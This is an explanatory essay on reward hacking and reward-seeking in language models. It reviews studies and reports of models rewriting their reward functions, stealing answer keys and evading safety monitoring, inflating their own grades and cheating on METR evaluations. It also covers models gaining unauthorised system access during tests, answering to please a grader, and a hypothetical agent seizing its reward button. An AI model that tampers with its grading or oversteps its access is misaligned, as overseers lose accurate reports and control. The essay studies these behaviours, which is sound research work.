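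Good behaviour can also mislead an observer about an agent's motive. One of the gridworlds that Çağatan and Zhao adapted tests whether an agent will let itself be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from Alibaba, made no attempt to avoid the interruption and so got a hidden score of 41.27, around the estimated maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for something to collect.

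## Language models that alter their tests or grade themselves: reward hacking in current use

Large language models make the question of motive more pressing, because they can find flaws in their tests that nobody planted and can write out reasons for what they do. Most current models learn first by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets a task, such as fixing a program, and a grader (a set of automatic tests, another model or a person) scores the attempt. The score is the reward signal, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well.

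A coding model can cheat in ways similar to the cleaning robot's. It can write a program that only returns the answers the tests expect, which is like pushing dirt under the rug. It can give the tests false output, like a robot that covers its camera. Or it can change the tests or the recorded result, like a robot that edits its counting program or its stored score.

### From easy loopholes to the reward function

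In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which reviews the study, some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. Neither retraining them not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

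Denison and colleagues called this "reward tampering", using the term as Everitt does. The tampering resembles the robot's edit to its counting program, while the simpler, earlier gaming is more like the rug example. According to the review, such a series of tasks may not arise naturally in training. A low rate can still matter in a heavily used system, because a rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand cases in a million attempts.

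Later work used more realistic tasks. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of misalignment that emerged from reward hacking in training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 Anthropic training environments that they knew were hackable. They wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if the developer made little effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

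In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked systems outside its task to get the answer key. It was also willing to change the function that computed its reward, and it tried to evade safety monitoring. Its written reasoning focused on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, or no bad behaviour that would earn a reward. The starting version of the model never made unauthorised attacks, which suggests that the extra training caused them. However, this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of more reinforcement learning in general.

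Qi and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean cheating on a task in training, and they treat the tampering as a more severe behaviour that grew out of it. The tampering again resembles an edit to the counting program. Stealing an answer key is closest to the rug example because the scoring process still works as designed, although the robot did have to do something to the floor.

### Models that set their own grades

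Africa and Ting tested a much simpler opportunity in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
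|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external check |
| Honest | Yes | An external check |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so control over the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

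The remaining 0.55 may not be overconfidence either. "Accuracy" for summaries was a ROUGE score, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score poorly, and a model would be right to grade it highly.

Their theoretical argument is short. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a manipulative action always earns 1, and honest work earns at most r_task, which is less than 1. A reward received one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is below 1. Manipulating at every step is worth

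1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly once and manipulates from then on gets at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r_task, which is always positive. If honest work earns 0.8, the agent gets 0.2 less by taking one honest step, however heavily it discounts future reward.

This predicts high grades but not bad answers. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward doesn't depend on the answer, so a correct answer and nonsense get the same reward if both are graded 1. Llama mostly abandoned the task, but Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

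Africa and Ting call the inflation wireheading, their word for tampering with the observation channel. In their equations the grade is an observation, which suggests a comparison with the robot that has a covered camera. In practice the model writes down the number that becomes its reward, so it is more like the robot that edits its stored score. The important difference is that the experimenters let the model set its own grade. It used the grading process exactly as they had built it, and one could reasonably say that it gamed a badly chosen objective without tampering with anything.

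The researchers found that separating a model's grade of its own work from its reward reduced the inflation, but they warned that this might not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how people use its grades might inflate them to influence whether a company deploys it.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

How capable a model appears can depend on what counts as cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up.

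METR uses the term "cheating", which it defines as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some of its examples, the model extracted information about hidden tests or found hidden code that described the expected answer. The definition describes the model's behavior, so METR can apply it without determining the model's goals.

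| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same attempts can give very different success rates. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, with 6 honest successes, 6 honest failures and 8 cases of cheating. Its success rate is

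- 6/20 = 30% if cheating counts as failure
- 6/12 = 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts
- 14/20 = 70% if cheating counts as success

With these numbers, tasks of this length would be beyond the model's 50% horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

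Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly. Discarding attempts that involved cheating removed all of METR's data for several of the most informative long tasks, and will overrate a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes does measure a model's ability to get a passing result by any available means, but a model that finds a hidden answer has not shown that it can do a seven-week job when no answer is available.

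METR's examples also fit the older names awkwardly. The model read things it was not supposed to read, but nothing in the examples suggests that it altered the final score or the process that computed it. They are therefore specification gaming in Everitt's sense, and none of the 270 hours depends on wireheading.

### What laboratories call it

Anthropic's usual term is "reward hacking". Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes tests the company ran before release, covers reward hacking in the alignment assessment, along with sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. For a later model, Mythos Preview, a third-party summary titled *Reward Hacking* reports more specific labels. In two cases of "grader hacking", the model changed the scoring system to always return perfect scores, just as the cleaning robot could change its counting program. In two cases of "cheating with self-awareness",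 the model used unfair methods after considering whether they were ethical.

The same kind of behaviour can attract praise. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way around a rule against certain modifications. The test marked this as a failure, but Anthropic, in a launch post quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*, called it creative problem solving that made the model feel like an advance. Anthropic added that "in other contexts" finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking. When the testers rewrote the policy to explicitly forbid every route to a modification, the model stopped using the loophole. This suggests that the model had followed the rule as written, and that whether its behaviour was called problem solving or reward hacking depended largely on whether the observer liked the result.

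*HARVE* (2026), an academic paper on making automatic graders harder to fool, stretches the term further. Its list of reward hacks includes invented legal sources, irrelevant Latin maxims, fluent but wrong answers, and even subtle errors that occur naturally. A subtle error can fool a grader without any attempt to exploit it, so this usage describes a weakness of the grader more than an act by the model. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses narrower terms. It coins "tool-call hacking" for a kind of reward hacking found in research agents that call outside tools, and uses "reward tampering" for manipulating the reward channel itself.

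Anthropic used different words again in its 2026 alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributed the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. They were trying to solve the exercises the testers had set, so it is not clear that anything corrupted a reward signal.

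The most serious incident raises the question of delusion instead. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. This looks like a belief held against the evidence, which Tyler's definition of delusion requires, but it is uncertain whether the model believed what it wrote. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to think it came from a real system.

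Mele's account of self-deception fits this better than the clinical definitions, because the task seems to have biased how the model treated its evidence. Or the model may not have held the belief and just written a convenient excuse. Anthropic now says its first report relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

### Does a model want its reward?

Words such as "cheating" suggest that the model wanted a high score. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has argued since 2022 that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, so the trained model need not seek reward or even represent it.

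Africa and Ting's experiment illustrates his point well. They used a standard method called REINFORCE, which changes the model's parameters θ after each attempt in proportion to

(r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives response a to prompt s, and b is a running average of recent rewards. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in θ that raises π(a | s) fastest. The reward r affects the size and sign of the update, but the model doesn't receive it as an input.

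Suppose b is 0.6. Training makes a self-grade of 0.9 more likely, because r − b is 0.3, and a self-grade of 0.4 less likely, because r − b is −0.2. Many updates will push the grades towards 1 even if the model doesn't represent the fact that they are used as rewards. Africa and Ting describe a model that learns the causal link from its grade to its reward and exploits it. Their results are equally consistent with a model that has only learned to give high grades.

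Under Turner's test, an AI is a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He imagined an AI that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training would reinforce whatever the AI was computing at the time, which probably concerned rubbish. If the AI later discovers the button that delivers the reward, it can predict that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead to less rubbish in the bin, which gives it a reason not to press the button. Omohundro's chess program declines to edit its counter for much the same reason, although Turner's AI acquired its goal through training.

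He also answered two arguments for the opposite view:

- Training selects for high reward, so it might be expected to produce agents that seek reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce people who seek to maximise it. Selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects just as strongly.
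- Mathematical theorems show that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replied that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. Otherwise they would imply that a person must eventually cross the world to take the most rewarding drug.

The evolution example shows that selection can fail to produce a creature that seeks what it was selected for, but not how often this happens. Turner accepts that AIXI would seek reward, because it is defined to, and that some people care about reward for its own sake. His original argument was mainly about methods like REINFORCE, in which the agent does not plan by predicting rewards. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms (recorded in the online question *When is reward ever the optimization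 target*).

Turner had asked why an AI in early training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he conceded that a language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. If the model thinks "this will score well" and its answer does score well, training may reinforce that thought. Experiments can test whether this happens.

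On Turner's view, altering a test is not in itself wireheading, because a model can do it without pursuing reward. For example, it might have learned to add a line that skips any difficult test. That line corrupts the reward signal, and Everitt could fairly call it tampering if the tests compute the reward.

### Suggestive names

Turner also warns that the technical terms imply unproven conclusions. "Reward" suggests something attractive to whoever receives it, and "agent" suggests a will. He objects to saying that a reward function gives an AI an incentive, since this implies that the AI already wants what the function measures. He quotes an older complaint that programmers name part of a program "understand" before showing that it understands anything, when the program would work just as well if they called that part G0034.

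Turner suggests "cognition-updater" as a more literal name for reward. The name avoids suggesting pleasure but implies that a program has cognition, and readers who doubt that will find it as loaded as "reward". "Reinforcement signal" would imply less. Turner does accept that some existing terms are useful and that researchers need them to communicate.

His warning applies to most of the names in this dispute. "Cheating" suggests that the model knew a rule and chose to break it, and "hacking" suggests skill and intent. METR avoids part of the problem by publishing a definition based on behaviour, but many people will read a headline about a model that cheats and never see the definition.

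The words used to describe reward hacking may also affect how models behave. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations of it. This training could increase or decrease reward hacking, depending on what the documents said. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. If the effect holds up, describing models as reward seekers could make them slightly more likely to seek reward.

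### When an agent would want its button pressed

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, thinks it would be fairly easy to build an agent that wants its reward button pressed. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of how good each situation is. Someone connects its reward function to a physical button. He expects the agent to want the button pressed if its designers do the following:

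1. They teach it a good deal about the world first.
2. They press the button a few times, because hearing about it is not enough, just as people get addicted to drugs by taking them and not by reading about them.
3. They let the agent see each press immediately before the reward arrives.
4. They make other sources of reward, such as curiosity, much weaker or turn them off.
5. They keep their promises about when they will press it, so that the agent trusts them.

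The third condition matters because of how the agent assigns credit. In a simplified version of temporal-difference learning, the value V of seeing the button pressed changes after each reward r by

V ← V + α(r − V)

If V starts at 0, the reward is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.5, three presses raise V to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The agent can then plan to get more presses. If the designers hide the button and deliver the reward when the agent sends a good email, sending the email gains the value instead.

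A reader objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes answered that addicts have many other desires that compete with the craving, which is why his fourth condition weakens or removes those other desires. He does not recommend the plan. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would try to seize the button and might get rid of the people who could interfere.

Byrnes does not call this wireheading. He told another reader that wanting someone to press the button is no more a wireheading motive than wanting to eat when hungry. Both events lead to reward, but the agent wants the event itself. It might know that a wire runs from the button through the wall to its own circuits and still not want to cut into the wall and short the wire. If it did so once, the reward would teach it to value that too, but until then it judges the plan by its existing values, just as someone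 can know how cocaine works and not want any.

Byrnes thinks he and Turner are both right. Turner denies that an agent must come to want its button pressed, and Byrnes describes how to make one that does. They are also mostly thinking of different kinds of agent. A language model trained by a method like REINFORCE is closer to Turner's kind, though it can also plan in its written reasoning.

The philosopher de Font Reaulx also separates reward from what an agent seeks, by comparing reward to the signal that light produces in the eye. The signal helps the brain estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object. If reward is similarly evidence of value, a manufactured reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. An agent that treated reward this way would resemble those of Dewey and of Everitt and Hutter, which learn from rewards without valuing them.

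### Models that reason about their graders

Some models do write about graders and rewards. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of the company's o3 model from a training stage that included no safety training. They looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, the model might consider whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for a requirement.

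Metagaming became more common as training went on. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly said that the task looked like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included such tests. Metagaming also rose in a task where the length of reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Yet successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this stage. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also gave the model some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study and found no misaligned behaviour.

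Later alignment training had mixed effects on metagaming. The rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% in a task that tempted the model to falsify records. Misaligned actions in the second task also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader.

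Written reasoning is also hard to interpret. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reviews the published examples and expresses doubt that they show what was claimed. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning about what its testers wanted it to think became so convoluted that it would support nearly any interpretation. Readers could not easily tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

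The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed a model's beliefs and measured its subsequent behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Because a model that is simply told about its grader may suspect a trick, they trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy was taught that the grader preferred a compact way of writing loops in Python while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other copy was taught the reverse.

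The "grader gap" is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the compact style. Let c be how often the model would use it if nobody had a preference, g the pull of the grader's preference and d the pull of the other authority's. If the effects simply add up, then

gap = (c + g − d) − (c − g + d) = 2(g − d)

If the articles merely make the compact style more familiar, c rises equally in both copies and the gap does not change. With c = 50%, g = 25 points and d = 5 points, the copies use the style 70% and 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points. The model might follow both authorities equally, so a gap of zero would not show that it ignores its grader.

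The grader gap tended to grow across successive versions of o3 from training without safety measures, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with honesty. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether a late version kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool than on whether an early version did.

They checked the measure on models whose behaviour they already knew. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points before Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained it to reward hack, and 86 points afterwards. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to reward hack less thoroughly. The initial 33-point gap suggests that gpt-oss-120b already gave the grader's wishes more weight than the other authority's.

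Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can skip tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a model that constantly thinks about the grader can behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that even "reward-seeking" is too broad a term, because models could have several similar motives that carry different risks.

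One of the o3 examples comes close to meeting Turner's definition. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. It gave up the task for the reward, but the definition requires an agent to do this reliably.

Even a model that always answered 4 might want the grader's approval, as Byrnes's agent wants someone to press the button, and not care about the number that the training program records.
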